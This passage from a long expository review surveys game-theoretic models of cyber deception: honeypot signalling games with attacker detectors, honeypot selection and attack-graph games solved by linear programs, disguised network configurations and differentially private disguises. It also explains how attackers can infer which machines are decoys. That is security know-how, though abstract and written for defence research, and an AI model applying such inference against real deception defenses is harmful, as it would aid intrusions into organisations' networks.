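The attacker spares a real system only when its detector mistakes that system for a honeypot. If the detector were perfect, the attacker would hit every real system and no honeypots, and the defender would get −10r, which is always worse than the 5 − 15r it gets when the attacker attacks everything. Pawlick and colleagues write that deceivers sometimes benefit from highly accurate detectors, but the defender does best when the detector is only just accurate enough for the attacker to act on it. With 10% honeypots, the defender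 gets −8.5 if the attacker ignores its detector, about −7.6 if the detector has β at 0.9 and α at 0.14, and −9 if the detector is perfect.

They conclude that defenders should not always try to eliminate leaks, since clues to deception can sometimes deter attackers. That is reasonable advice for a defender stuck with too few honeypots, but it doesn't help one who can choose the mix, because that defender's best payoff falls as detection improves. It is 0.59 without a detector (with 59% real systems), 0.48 against the weaker detector, and 0.33 against the better one.

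The gain also depends on the defender being unable to make binding promises. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, Min and Ederer (2025) study a sender who commits in advance to a rule for when to lie and wants the receiver to take the same action whatever the truth is. Weak lie detection changes neither side's payoff, because the sender compensates by lying more. Strong lie detection lowers the sender's payoff.

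Their sender has different aims from a defender with honeypots, but the same logic applies. A defender who can commit gains nothing from the detector, because it could build the detector's randomness into its own labels. With 65 real systems and 35 honeypots, it could promise to reveal 14 of the real ones and label all the others alike. Only 59% of the others would be real, so the attacker would not attack them, and the defender would get −0.89 per system, much better than the −3.08 it gets with the weaker detector and no commitment. But if the attacker believed such a promise, the defender would want to break it and hide the 14 as well. The detector helps because it makes the attacker hold back without having to trust the defender.

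### Which detectors are best, and for whom

Pawlick and colleagues also ask how to design a detector. They separate its quality, β − α, from its aggressiveness, α + β − 1. A designer who lowers the threshold for raising an alarm gets more true positives and more false positives.

In the regimes that have a single equilibrium, aggressive detectors provably make the sender more honest than conservative ones. The share of true labels is at least half with any aggressive detector and at most half with any conservative one. In the middle regime, the share with an aggressive detector is β/(α + β), which is 62% when β is 0.8 and α is 0.5. With a conservative detector of the same quality, where β is 0.5 and α is 0.2, it is 38%.

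The proof assumes that the attacker gains as much by being right about a real system as by being right about a honeypot. In the honeypot example these gains are 15 and 22, so the theorem can fail. If β is 0.8, α is 0.7 and 55% of systems are real, the defender labels everything as a honeypot and only 45% of the labels are true, even though the detector is aggressive.

Pawlick and colleagues report two further results from numerical experiments and leave the proofs to future work. The receiver's payoff never falls as the detector's quality improves. For a given quality, the receiver does best when the two error rates are equal (α = 1 − β). For example, when 60% of systems are real, the attacker gets 2.77 with β at 0.65 and α at 0.35, but 2.15 with either of the other two detectors of that quality.

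Both results look sound because they follow from the attack rates given earlier. The attacker hits more of the real systems and fewer of the honeypots if α + β falls towards 1 while β − α stays fixed, or if β − α rises while α + β stays fixed. The argument for conservative detectors is symmetric. Outside the middle regime, the attacker gets what it would get without a detector.

Yang, Yao and Zhou (2025) make a different recommendation in *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection*. They find that the designer should choose the lowest false-positive rate available for any given true-positive rate, and then an intermediate true-positive rate rather than the highest. They agree with Pawlick and colleagues that greater accuracy can be counterproductive. A more accurate detector discourages lying when the true-positive rate is high, but makes lying more common when the rate is low, because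 a lie that passes the check is more persuasive. Similarly, in the honeypot model, improving the detector's quality raises the share of true labels if the detector is aggressive and lowers it if the detector is conservative.

### What the detector actually detects

The detector in Pawlick and Zhu's model reacts to lies, and it catches a real system labelled as a honeypot as often as it catches a honeypot labelled as normal. They introduce this as a simplifying assumption, but it doesn't fit their main example, fuzzy benchmarking, which measures whether a machine is virtual regardless of what the defender says about it. Min and Ederer also distinguish detecting a lie from detecting the state of the world.

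If the test reads "virtual" for 80% of honeypots and 50% of real systems regardless of their label, the defender has no reason to change labels, and the single-label equilibrium survives at every share of real systems. When 37% to 70% of the systems are real, the attacker targets only those that the test doesn't flag, which are half of the real systems and a fifth of the honeypots.

Both players can again use pure strategies if the defender cannot disguise real systems as honeypots, a restriction that Xu and colleagues consider more realistic. The equilibria above depend on such disguises, with the defender disguising some of its real systems in the middle regime and all of them in the honeypot-heavy regime. If real systems always look normal, the attacker can be sure that anything labelled a honeypot is one, so the defender might as well label its honeypots as normal.

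These changes make deterrence much harder. The defender can no longer hide its real machines by labelling every machine a honeypot, so it needs enough honeypots to deter the attacker even when the detector raises no alarm. For 10,000 real machines, that takes about 17,000 honeypots against the weaker detector and 47,700 against the better one.

The defender still gains from being detectable. When 65% of systems are real, its payoff is about −2.6 with the weaker detector and −4.75 without one. This surprising result therefore also holds outside the mixed equilibrium in which Pawlick and Zhu found it.

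### If the error rates are not common knowledge

Pawlick and Zhu assume that both players know α and β, so the defender knows exactly how accurate the attacker's detector is. This seems unlikely, because an attacker can choose its test privately and, with fuzzy benchmarking, can make the test more accurate by running more instructions.

Suppose the defender believes that the attacker has the weaker detector. The defender keeps 47% of its systems real, labels everything as a honeypot and expects the attacker to withdraw, for a payoff of 0.47. If the attacker has the better detector, it attacks after every alarm, hitting 90% of real systems and 30% of honeypots, and the defender gets about −3.4. Keeping 32% of systems real gives the defender 0.32 against either detector, so it is the better choice if there is more than about a 4% chance that the attacker has the better detector.

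Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption in a separate model, where only the receiver knows the detector's true-positive rates. The sender can still work out its strategy, because its equilibrium conditions weight the receiver's possible responses by the prior and do not involve those rates. But the hidden fact in that model lies on a continuous scale, and lying itself lowers the sender's payoff. The model doesn't give the number of honeypots a defender should deploy against a detector of unknown quality.

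The attacker can also be wrong about its detector. Suppose it believes its timing test has β = 0.9 and α = 0.3, but the company also runs its real servers on virtual machines, so the test flags 90% of all systems, real or decoy. If 75% of systems are real and all systems carry the label "normal", an attacker who withdraws after every alarm will hit only 10% of the real systems. The defender then gets 0.05 per system, compared with −6.25 if the attacker had no test.

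The attacker could notice that something was wrong, since it should have seen alarms on only 45% of the machines. But it might wrongly conclude that every machine was a honeypot labelled as normal, because such a network would also set off alarms on 90% of its machines if the test worked as the attacker believed.

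## The honeypot selection game, where the defender chooses how decoys look

In most of the signalling games, every real system is worth the same to the attacker. On most networks a customer database is worth far more than a desktop computer, and an intruder has to choose where to strike. Pibil, Lisy and colleagues (2012), in *Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Allocation in Computer Networks*, model that choice. Their honeypot selection game has three steps:

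1. Chance draws the values of the real machines from a distribution that both players know.
2. The defender sees these values, adds a fixed number of honeypots and chooses how valuable each one looks.
3. The attacker sees the values of all the machines, in no particular order, and attacks one. It gets that machine's value if the machine is real and nothing if it is a honeypot.

The attacker also knows how many honeypots there are, which Pibil and colleagues call a worst-case assumption. Real machines always show their true value, so the defender can disguise only the honeypots.

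Suppose the real machines are worth 4 and 3, and the defender makes a honeypot look worth 5. A naive attacker attacks the honeypot. A more careful one decides that it looks too valuable to be real and attacks the machine worth 4.

### Inferring which entries are fake

The attacker's prior in this game is over whole networks. When the attacker sees a list of values, it uses Bayes' rule to weight each real network that could have produced the list by how common that network is and how often the defender would turn it into this list.

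The following example is invented and does not come from Pibil and colleagues. A network has two real machines and one honeypot. Each real machine has a 20% chance of being worth 3 and is otherwise worth 1, and the defender can make the honeypot look worth 1 or 3. Out of 100 such networks, 64 have two real machines worth 1, 32 have one of each and 4 have two real machines worth 3.

Suppose the defender always makes the honeypot look worth 3. An attacker who always goes for the highest value gets only 0.56 on average. But an attacker who knows the policy can tell that the 3 in the list (3, 1, 1) is fake, because a network with a real 3 would show at least two 3s. It therefore attacks one of the 1s, which must be real. Over all lists it averages 1.20, more than twice as much as the naive attacker.

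Under the best policy, the honeypot looks worth 3 whenever the two real machines have the same value. If their values differ, it looks worth 1 in 80% of cases and 3 in the rest. The list (3, 1, 1) then comes from 64 networks in which the 3 is fake and 25.6 in which it is real. The posterior probability of being the honeypot is therefore 64/89.6, or 71%, for the 3 and about 14% for each 1. Attacking the 3 is worth 0.29 × 3 and attacking a 1 is worth 0.86 × 1. Both come to about 0.86, so the attacker is indifferent.

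The attacker's average payoff, which is also the defender's average loss, depends on the policy as follows:

| How the honeypot looks | Attacker who goes for the highest value | Attacker who knows the policy |
|---|---|---|
| No honeypot | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| Always worth 1 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Always worth 3 | 0.56 | 1.20 |
| Worth 1 or 3 with equal probability | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Same as the most valuable real machine | 0.99 | 0.99 |
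| Best mix | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Always using the most valuable disguise is by far the best policy against a naive attacker, but against an informed one it does worse than choosing the disguise by coin toss. The simple rule of copying the most valuable real machine comes within 5% of the best mix of disguises here.

The attacker never withdraws in this game, because it loses nothing by hitting a honeypot. Honeypots can only divert it to a less valuable target or waste its one attack.

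### Solving the game as a linear program

The game is zero-sum, which leaves out the cost of running honeypots and anything the defender learns from a trapped intruder. *A Non-Zero-Sum Game Model for Optimal Cyber Defense Strategies* (2025) drops the zero-sum assumption and includes the costs of both exploits and honeypots. Pibil and colleagues keep it because the game is faster to solve and the solution guarantees a limit on the attacker's average payoff. In the example, no attacker, rational or not, can average more than 0.94 against the defender's best mix.

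The game also has imperfect information, because different networks can produce the same list and the attacker has to treat them alike. Game theorists call a group of such networks an information set. On seeing (3, 1, 1), for example, the attacker cannot attack the 3 only when it is real.

Pibil and colleagues solve the game using the sequence form, which needs a probability only for each sequence of moves, such as "chance draws this network, then the defender adds this honeypot". With ten possible networks and two disguises for each, there are 20 such sequences. Another way to solve the game would be to list every complete plan the defender could follow, but there are 1,024 of these because each plan chooses a disguise in advance for every possible network.

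Let p(x) be the prior probability of network x, and w(x, y) the probability that chance draws that network and the defender turns it into list y. Let u(x, y, i) be the attacker's expected payoff from attacking target i in that case. The defender's linear program is:

minimise the sum of v(y) over all lists y, subject to

- v(y) ≥ the sum over x of w(x, y) × u(x, y, i), for every list y and every target i;
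- the sum over y of w(x, y) = p(x), for every network x;
- w(x, y) ≥ 0.

The first constraint makes v(y) at least the attacker's payoff from its best target on that list. For (3, 1, 1), let w₁ be the probability that the list appears with a fake 3 and w₂ the probability that it appears with a real 3. Attacking the 3 gives 3w₂, and attacking a 1 gives w₁ + w₂/2, since one of the two 1s is fake when the 3 is real. At the solution, w₁ is 0.64 and w₂ is 0.256, so both attacks give 0.768.

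The program uses Bayes' rule implicitly, since dividing w₁ and w₂ by the probability of seeing the list would turn them into posteriors without changing which target is best.

A corresponding program gives the attacker's strategy. In the example, the attacker should attack the 3 in (3, 1, 1) 40% of the time. If it attacked the 3 less often, the defender would do better to leave real 3s standing alone.

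Pibil and colleagues warn that the program can grow exponentially with the number of machines. Ten machines with four possible values give up to 4¹⁰ lists of values, or about a million, but only 286 are distinct because the order of a list carries no information. For 100 machines, there are 176,851 distinct lists with four values and more than four trillion with ten. A defender solving the game for a large network should therefore group its machines by value into a few broad categories.

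The defender can also rule out some disguises in advance. On the list (4, 3, 1) with one honeypot, an attacker who tosses a coin between the 4 and the 3 gets at least 1.5 on average, even if the 4 is fake. That is more than the 1 can yield, so the attacker will never choose the 1, and a honeypot made to look worth 1 would be wasted.

### What the best mix looks like

Pibil and colleagues solved the game for five real machines with values from 1 to 4 and up to five honeypots. They compared the equilibrium mix with two simple policies, one that gives every honeypot the highest value and one that picks the values at random.

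With no honeypots and all values equally likely, the attacker's average payoff is 3.73. If the defender adds one honeypot that looks worth 4, the payoff of an attacker who knows the policy falls to 2.87. Four more honeypots of the same kind lower it only to 2.74, because the attacker can usually attack a real machine worth 3 instead. Pibil and colleagues also report almost no benefit from the second honeypot onwards. Random values do slightly better as honeypots are added, while the equilibrium mix keeps reducing the attacker's payoff substantially.

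When there are as many honeypots as real machines, an attacker who picks a target at random does almost as well against the equilibrium mix as one who plays optimally, so the apparent values are nearly useless for choosing a target.

The equilibrium mix almost never includes honeypots that look worth 1, and it includes honeypots that look worth 2 mainly when there are many honeypots. Otherwise the proportions change little as honeypots are added, so Pibil and colleagues suggest that administrators can keep roughly the same ratio. They also tried a more typical network, in which 62.5% of machines are worth 1 and only about 6% are worth 4. The best mix then has fewer honeypots that look worth 4 and more that look worth less, because a honeypot that looks like a rare kind of machine is more suspicious and there are more low-value machines to protect.

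### Probes that can give wrong answers

In an extension of the game, the attacker can probe a few machines before attacking. Each probe returns "real" or "honeypot", with error rates that the defender can't influence, as with the detectors in the signalling games. Pibil and colleagues assume that a probe correctly identifies a real machine 90% of the time and a honeypot 70% of the time.

In the two-machine example, suppose the attacker sees (3, 1, 1) and can make one probe. Before probing, the attacker believes the 3 has a 71% chance of being the honeypot. If it probes the 3 and the answer is "real", that probability falls to 45% and the attacker attacks the 3. If the answer is "honeypot", the probability rises to 95% and the attacker attacks a 1 instead. The probe raises the attacker's expected payoff on this list from 0.86 to 1.29.

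The answer also changes the attacker's beliefs about the machines it didn't probe. There is exactly one honeypot, so a "real" answer for the 3 raises the probability that each 1 is fake from 14% to 27%. Pibil and colleagues track this by assigning a probability to each possible arrangement of honeypots and updating all of them after every probe. For arrangements with a honeypot in the probed position, their printed formula mistakenly multiplies the likelihood by one minus the arrangement's previous probability, when Bayes' rule requires the previous probability itself.

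If the defender kept its old policy, one probe would raise the attacker's overall average from 0.94 to 1.41. The defender can reduce the average to 1.36 by using the more valuable disguise more often. When the real machines are worth 1 and 3, the honeypot should look like a machine worth 1 in 36% of cases instead of 80%. A probe can easily confirm the real machine worth 3 when no other machine looks like it, so the honeypot should imitate it more often.

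Pibil and colleagues find the same shift in their larger game, where the attacker has three probes and the equilibrium mix contains more honeypots of the highest value. Giving every honeypot the highest value also beats choosing values at random, the reverse of the result without probes, but the equilibrium mix still beats both. Probes make the game much harder to solve, because the program grows exponentially with their number.

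### Attacks that take several steps

Both versions of the game end with one attack on one machine, but intruders often have to break into one machine to reach another. In *Approximate Solutions for Attack Graph Games with Imperfect Information*, Durkota, Lisý and colleagues represent this with an attack graph, a map of the exploits available on a network. Each exploit has preconditions, a probability of success and a cost, and some bring a reward. Existing software can generate the graph from a network scan.

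The attacker chooses a policy that specifies which exploit to try first, what to do after each success or failure, and when to stop. Touching a honeypot ends the attack. The attacker sees how many machines there are of each type, such as servers or databases, but not which are real. As in the simpler game, the attacker has a prior over the networks the company might have, and different networks can look identical once the defender has added honeypots.

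In a workshop version of the paper, Durkota and colleagues use a small example to show how the attacker's beliefs change during an attack. A company has a database, a server and a third machine of unknown type, and the defender adds one honeypot. The attacker sees two databases and two servers, so either a server or a database is fake. An exploit against a real server works 40% of the time. If one server is fake, the attacker has only a 50% chance of picking the real one, so the exploit succeeds 20% of the time. Suppose the attacker initially considers the two possibilities equally likely. If the exploit succeeds, the probability that the fake is a server falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third. The probability that it is a database rises to two thirds, which gives the attacker reason to be more wary of the databases.

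When every machine can be attacked directly, an exploit with success probability s, reward r and cost c is worth trying only if the probability of hitting a honeypot is below 1 − c/(sr). This is the attack threshold G/(G + L) again, with G = sr − c and L = c. The threshold tends to be high because c is usually small compared with r. For a reward of 1,000, a success rate of 70% and a cost of 7.5, it is about 99%. If the attacker also loses 200 when a honeypot exposes it, the threshold falls to 77%.

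The game isn't zero-sum, because the attacker pays for exploits and the defender pays for honeypots. Durkota and colleagues treat it as a Stackelberg game with the defender as leader. Finding the exact solution is NP-hard in general, and computing time can increase very quickly as networks grow, so they developed faster approximations. In a case study with 15 possible networks and two honeypots, the best approximation took about three seconds and found a strategy that limited the defender's expected loss to 645. No strategy could bring the loss below 643, and one that ignored the attacker's uncertainty about the network lost 699.

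Part of the improvement comes from a rare bluff. In one of the possible networks, the defender adds a fake workstation and a fake server. The attacker can reach the database through either a workstation or a server, and prefers the server because it is also valuable in itself. In another network, where both workstations are real, the defender sometimes adds a fake database and a fake server instead, which makes the two networks look the same. The bluff has a probability of only 3.7%, but it makes workstations look slightly safer to attack than servers. The attacker therefore goes through a workstation and leaves the server alone, and the defender's expected loss falls from 600 to 538.

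### A real machine that looks too good to be true

The defender's best strategy can also make the attacker avoid a real machine. *Case Studies of Network Defense with Attack Graph Games* (Durkota, Lisý and colleagues, 2016) models a television company's network, based on one the Swedish Defence Research Agency had used for exercises. A PC called adtv is attractive to attackers, but the attacker doesn't know beforehand whether the network includes it. The defender has three honeypots.

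If the company had no adtv, the defender would often add a fake one. An attacker who sees a single adtv therefore believes it has a 65% chance of being a honeypot and attacks a web server instead, even though the adtv on this network is real. The defender adds a fake adtv next to the real one 75% of the time. The attacker then attacks one of the two, because a 50% risk of attacking the honeypot is acceptable.

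This only works if the attacker knows how the company would have placed its honeypots if its network had been different. Durkota and colleagues argue that a motivated attacker could compute the defender's strategy or learn it from experience. That is plausible if many companies use the same software to place their honeypots, but less so for a company that places them on its own.

### How much the attacker's uncertainty is worth

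Durkota (2018), in *Game Theoretic Approach to Security Configuration Problems*, measured how much the defender gains by exploiting the attacker's uncertainty about the network. The baseline was an attacker who knows how many honeypots of each type there are but not which machines they are. In four of the five kinds of network tested, planning for the less informed attacker improved the defender's payoff by only 1% to 3%. A defender who planned for that attacker but faced the better-informed one lost up to 9%. The percentages were much larger in the fifth kind of network, partly because the defender's payoffs there were close to zero.

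The choice of machines to copy mattered far more. Simple rules, such as always copying the most valuable type, left the defender about 56% worse off on average than the best strategy. On a typical business network, the expected loss with no honeypots was 53% higher than with one well-placed honeypot and 185% higher than with up to three.

These gains depend on good estimates of how likely each exploit is to succeed. In Durkota's tests, errors of up to 20 percentage points in those probabilities reduced the defender's payoff by about 25%, while errors of up to 20% in the exploits' costs or the machines' values reduced it by about 5%.

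The equilibrium strategy also isn't necessarily the best one against people. Durkota and colleagues asked 45 people, including security company employees and participants in a malware seminar, to place honeypots and plan attacks on small networks. The table gives the defender's average loss:

| Defence | Against the best possible attack | Against the respondents' average attack |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 207 | 189 |
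| Respondents' average defence | 262 | 164 |
| Defence designed to beat the respondents | 302 | 111 |

The respondents' attacks were predictable enough for a tailored defence to cut the loss by about 40% compared with the equilibrium strategy. But this defence did worst against an attacker who had worked it out. Durkota and colleagues suggest that a defender could start with the respondents' average defence and switch to the equilibrium strategy as attackers adapt.

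## The Cyber Deception Game with informed and naive attackers

*Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (Schlenker, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) describes the Cyber Deception Game, in which the defender can disguise any machine on the network, not only its honeypots as in the honeypot selection game. The game models intruders who map a network with a scanning tool such as Nmap before attacking it. A scan reports a machine's operating system, web server and other software, and the defender can falsify some of this information.

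False answers to scans help the defender because most exploits work only against particular software. Suppose one of three machines runs the NGINX web server and the attacker has an exploit for NGINX. True answers would show the attacker which machine to attack, but if the defender lies about the web servers, the attacker may have to try the exploit on all three.

### True and observed configurations

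Each machine has a true configuration, which determines its value to the attacker, and an observed configuration, which is what a scan shows. The defender chooses the observed configurations, but some disguises are technically impossible. Each possible disguise has a cost, and the total must stay within a budget. The attacker then attacks one machine and gains its true value, which the defender loses. Values can be negative, so the network can include honeypots, where, for example, an attack that seems to succeed yields only fake data.

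The attacker can't distinguish between machines with the same observed configuration, so it can only choose one such configuration and attack a random machine that has it. If four machines look alike and one is a database, the attacker's posterior probability of hitting the database is 25%. Its expected payoff from choosing an observed configuration is the average value of the machines that share it.

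Schlenker and colleagues give an example with three machines worth 10, 0 and 6 to the attacker. The machine worth 10 can only look like one kind of server, which I'll call Linux, and the machine worth 6 can only look like another, which I'll call Windows. The machine worth 0 can look like either. If it looks like Linux, the two Linux machines are worth 5 on average, so the attacker chooses the Windows machine and gets 6. If it looks like Windows, the two Windows machines are worth 3 on average, so the attacker chooses the only Linux machine and gets 10. The defender should therefore make the worthless machine look like Linux to hide the most valuable one.

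No disguise could reduce the attacker's payoff below 16/3 (about 5.33), the average value of the three machines. At least one group must have an average at or above the overall average, however the defender groups the machines. The defender reaches this limit if every group has the same average, and the simplest way to do that is to make all the machines look identical. This strategy is optimal whenever it is possible and affordable.

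### Why the disguise is fixed

In most Stackelberg security games, the defender commits to probabilities. Schlenker and colleagues let the defender give each machine only one fixed disguise, because administrators rarely change their networks and an attacker can study the same view for a long time.

This restriction can hurt the defender. Suppose a network has four machines worth 6, 6, 4 and 0. One machine worth 6 must look like Linux and the other like Windows, while the remaining two can look like either. The best fixed disguise groups the 4 with one 6 and the 0 with the other, and the attacker gets 5 on average by attacking the group with the 4. If the defender tossed a coin to decide which went where, and the attacker knew only the odds, each group would be worth 4 on average. But the defender would toss the coin once and then keep the disguise for months, and an attacker who learned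 the result would get 5 again.

### What the attacker knows

Schlenker and colleagues consider two extreme kinds of attacker. A powerful, or informed, attacker knows the true values, the possible disguises and how many machines of each true configuration the defender has given each appearance. It might have learned this from an insider or a leak. It doesn't know which machine is which, but it can compute the correct posterior for every appearance. A naive attacker ranks the appearances in a fixed order that doesn't depend on the defender's strategy. It might use a public database of vulnerabilities to rank them and attack whatever looks most vulnerable.

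The best disguise against one can be a bad choice against the other. The table shows the attacker's payoff in the three-machine example:

| Disguise of the machine worth 0 | Informed attacker | Naive attacker who prefers Linux | Naive attacker who prefers Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, with the 10 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Windows, with the 6 | 10 | 10 | 3 |

Against an informed attacker, the defender has to make every group of machines unattractive. Against a naive attacker, the defender only has to fill the attacker's favourite group with machines of little value, and can leave a valuable machine exposed under an appearance the attacker will ignore. If the attacker is sure to prefer Windows, the defender can cut its loss from 6 to 3 by exploiting that preference, but the same strategy loses 10 if the attacker turns out to be informed. It lowers the expected loss only if the chance of an informed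 attacker is below 3/7, or about 43%.

The defender also needs to know which appearance a naive attacker prefers. If it expects a preference for Windows and the attacker prefers Linux, it loses 10, as much as it would with the same disguise against an informed attacker. With the disguise designed for an informed attacker, the defender never loses more than 6, whatever the attacker knows or believes.

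Schlenker and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 5 to 20 machines and ten possible appearances. Planning for a naive attacker led to much larger losses if the attacker was actually informed, except on the smallest networks. Planning for an informed attacker gave up most of the possible advantage over a naive one. They point out that real attackers probably fall somewhere between the two. A naive attacker in this game makes only one choice, so the model doesn't cover what the attacker might learn during a longer attack, which hypergames address.

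### Why finding the best disguise is hard

Finding the best disguise against an informed attacker is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for many other difficult problems. One of these is Partition, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum.

Schlenker and colleagues show how to turn any Partition problem into a Cyber Deception Game. For each number in a set that adds up to 2r, they create a machine with that value that can look like either Linux or Windows. They then add two machines worth −r each, one that must look like Linux and one that must look like Windows. The values add up to zero, so the attacker's payoff can't fall below zero. It is exactly zero only if the machines that look like Linux and those that look like Windows each add up to zero, which requires the original numbers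 in each group to add up to r.

For example, the numbers 5, 4, 3 and 2 add up to 14, so the two extra machines are worth −7 each. Putting 5 and 2 in one group and 4 and 3 in the other reduces the attacker's payoff to zero. With 4, 1 and 1, no equal split exists, and the best disguise still leaves the attacker with 0.5. Anyone who could quickly find the best disguise could therefore quickly solve Partition.

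The problem is easy if the attacker is naive and the defender has no budget limit. For each appearance, the defender works out the lowest average value that the group of machines with that appearance could have if the attacker chose it. No machine can have an appearance that the attacker likes better, so machines that cannot be given a less attractive appearance must join the group. The defender then adds other eligible machines, starting with the least valuable, as long as they lower the average.

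With a budget limit, this problem is NP-hard too. The defender has to decide which valuable machines to move out of the attacker's favourite group when each move uses a different amount of the budget. This is the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit.

### Exact and approximate solutions

The exact method for an informed attacker is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let x(i, j) be 1 if machine i has appearance j and 0 otherwise. The defender minimises u, the attacker's best payoff, subject to

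u × (number of machines with appearance j) ≥ total value of those machines, for every appearance j.

The left side multiplies u by the x variables, so it isn't linear. Schlenker and colleagues replace each product u × x(i, j) with a new variable z(i, j) and add two constraints, where L and H are the lowest and highest machine values:

- L × x(i, j) ≤ z(i, j) ≤ H × x(i, j);
- u − H × (1 − x(i, j)) ≤ z(i, j) ≤ u − L × (1 − x(i, j)).

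The first constraint forces z(i, j) to be 0 when x(i, j) is 0, and the second forces it to equal u when x(i, j) is 1. This removes the product, so standard software can solve the program. Schlenker's thesis, *Game Theoretic Deception and Threat Screening for Cyber Security* (2018), also includes a bisection algorithm, which repeatedly halves the range in which the answer can lie.

The approximate method is a greedy algorithm that puts the machines in random order and disguises them one at a time. For each machine, it chooses the appearance within the budget that minimizes the attacker's best payoff among the machines disguised so far. In the three-machine example, the order 10, 0, 6 leads to the best disguise, but the order 6, 0, 10 does not because the method gives the 6 and the 0 the same appearance before it reaches the 10. Schlenker and colleagues therefore repeat the process with 1,000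 random orders and keep the best result.

On simulated networks with 15 machines, the exact program slowed down sharply as the number of possible appearances grew, while the greedy method always finished in under a second. On average, the greedy method let the attacker gain between 1.8% and 3.4% more than the optimum. It found an optimal disguise in 142 of 150 networks with 10 machines and 96 of 150 with 20 machines. With 20 machines and 10 appearances, it succeeded in only 9 of 30 networks, but the average loss was only 3.2%.

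These networks had machine values drawn evenly between 1 and 10. The greedy method might do worse on a network where a few machines are worth far more than the rest. Schlenker and colleagues constructed cases in which very many orders give a result worse than the optimum by a factor that grows with the number of machines.

### When the attacker and defender value machines differently

*General-Sum Cyber Deception Games under Partial Attacker Valuation Information* (Thakoor, Tambe and colleagues, 2019) assigns each machine separate values for the attacker and the defender, because a thief looking for credit card numbers may have little interest in the files that matter most to the defender.

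In their example, the constraints let the defender choose only how to disguise a machine worth 11 to the attacker. If the defender groups it with two machines worth 2, the attacker targets another group and gets 7, while the defender gets 8. If the defender groups it with a machine worth 5 instead, the attacker targets that pair and gets 8, but the defender gets 9 because losing those machines does less harm. A defender who only minimised the attacker's payoff would choose the first grouping and get 8 instead of 9.

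Making every machine look the same is no longer always best either. Suppose the attacker gains 5 and the defender loses 10 if the attacker takes one machine, while the attacker gains 6 and the defender loses 1 if the attacker takes another. If the machines look alike, the defender loses 5.5 on average. If the defender shows both truthfully, the attacker takes the second machine and the defender loses 1.

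Ties matter in this version because two groups can be worth the same to the attacker but not to the defender. Models usually assume that the attacker picks the one the defender prefers, because the defender can shift its probabilities slightly to break the tie. A defender with a fixed disguise has no probabilities to shift, so Thakoor and colleagues assume the attacker picks the group that is worst for the defender.

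If the defender is unsure of the attacker's values, Thakoor and colleagues suggest that it minimise its maximum regret. Regret is the difference between the defender's loss and the loss it would have had with the best disguise for the attacker it faced. The same rule works when the defender is unsure what the attacker knows. In the earlier table, disguising the worthless machine as Linux has a maximum regret of 3, which occurs against a naive attacker who prefers Windows. Disguising it as Windows has a maximum regret of 5, so Linux is the better choice. They report no experiments with this approach.

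*Exploiting Bounded Rationality in Risk-based Cyber Camouflage Games*, a follow-up by Thakoor, Jabbari and colleagues, drops the assumption that every attack succeeds. The attacker must choose an exploit as well as an appearance to attack, and it gains nothing if the exploit doesn't match the machine's true configuration. This makes disguises more effective. If all three machines in the earlier example could look alike, an attacker with the right exploit for the machine worth 10 would hit that machine a third of the time and get 3.33 on average, compared with 5.33 in the original game.

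If disguises are free and unrestricted, the defender in this version never needs more than two appearances, even when the players value outcomes differently. The follow-up also covers risk-averse attackers, who prefer a fairly safe gain to a larger but less likely one. Aggarwal, Jabbari and colleagues tested this approach on people in *Human-Subject Experiments on Risk-Based Cyber Camouflage Games*.

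### Limiting what the attacker can infer

A fixed disguise can also leak information when the network changes. Suppose an attacker knows that two of three machines have configuration A and one has configuration B. If the defender removes a machine and none with configuration B remain, the attacker can infer the true configuration of all three.

*A Differentially Private Game Theoretic Approach for Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing whether any particular individual belongs to it. A random disguise is ε-differentially private if, for any two networks that differ by one machine, no observation is more than e^ε times as likely under one network as under the other.

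By Bayes' rule, the attacker's posterior odds are its prior odds multiplied by the ratio of these likelihoods. One observation can therefore change the odds by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.3, the factor is 1.35, and an attacker who thought the two networks equally likely would then give each a probability between 43% and 57%. The limit holds for any prior and any amount of computing power, so the defender doesn't need to know whether the attacker is informed or naive.

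In each round of Ye and colleagues' game, the defender adds random noise to the number of machines with each configuration. If the total goes up, the defender adds honeypots, and if it goes down, the defender takes machines offline. The defender then disguises the remaining machines, again partly at random. The attacker uses Bayes' rule to estimate the true configuration behind each appearance. For example, if the attacker has attacked 10 machines that had a certain true configuration and 4 of them looked like Linux, it uses 40% as the likelihood that a machine with that configuration looks like Linux.

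In simulations, Ye and colleagues compared this approach with a greedy rule based on Schlenker and colleagues' work and with a partly random version of that rule. They report that the attacker gained about 30% to 40% less overall under their approach, while the defender's costs were 5% to 8% higher. In one set of simulations, however, the attacker gained only about 12% less than under the partly random rule. An attacker trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, did better than the Bayesian attacker against both greedy rules but not against the private approach.

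The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from privacy, because only the private defender could add honeypots or take machines offline. With 100 machines, 10 configurations and ε at 0.3, the paper's formula adds noise that changes each count by about 33 on average, although a typical configuration has only 10 machines. Each machine belongs to one configuration, so noise a tenth as large would hide the addition or removal of a machine equally well.

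The protection also weakens with repetition. After ten rounds with ε at 0.3, the odds can change by a factor of up to e³, or about 20, which is enough to raise the attacker's belief from 50% to 95%. Ye and colleagues give a formula for how many rounds the defender can play before exceeding a chosen total ε, but it allows far too many. For a total of 3, it gives about 545 rounds instead of 10. In their proof, they limit the average amount the attacker learns and treat this as a limit on the most it could learn.

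Their simulated attacker learned much more slowly than the worst case. Its gains rose noticeably only after about 2,000 rounds, and few intruders would get that many attempts. But Schlenker and colleagues had kept the network's disguise fixed because few administrators would change it every round.

### When the attacker makes mistakes

The informed attacker in the original game always picks the best target. The attacker in Rahman and colleagues' quantal Stackelberg model also knows the defender's strategy, but it sometimes picks a poor target. It does this less often when its λ is higher, and the defender has to estimate λ.

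Rahman and colleagues examined what happens when that estimate is wrong. In each of four games, they planned for six values of λ between 0.5 and 50 and tested each plan against attackers with each of those values. The quantal plan beat the standard Stackelberg plan in all 144 combinations.

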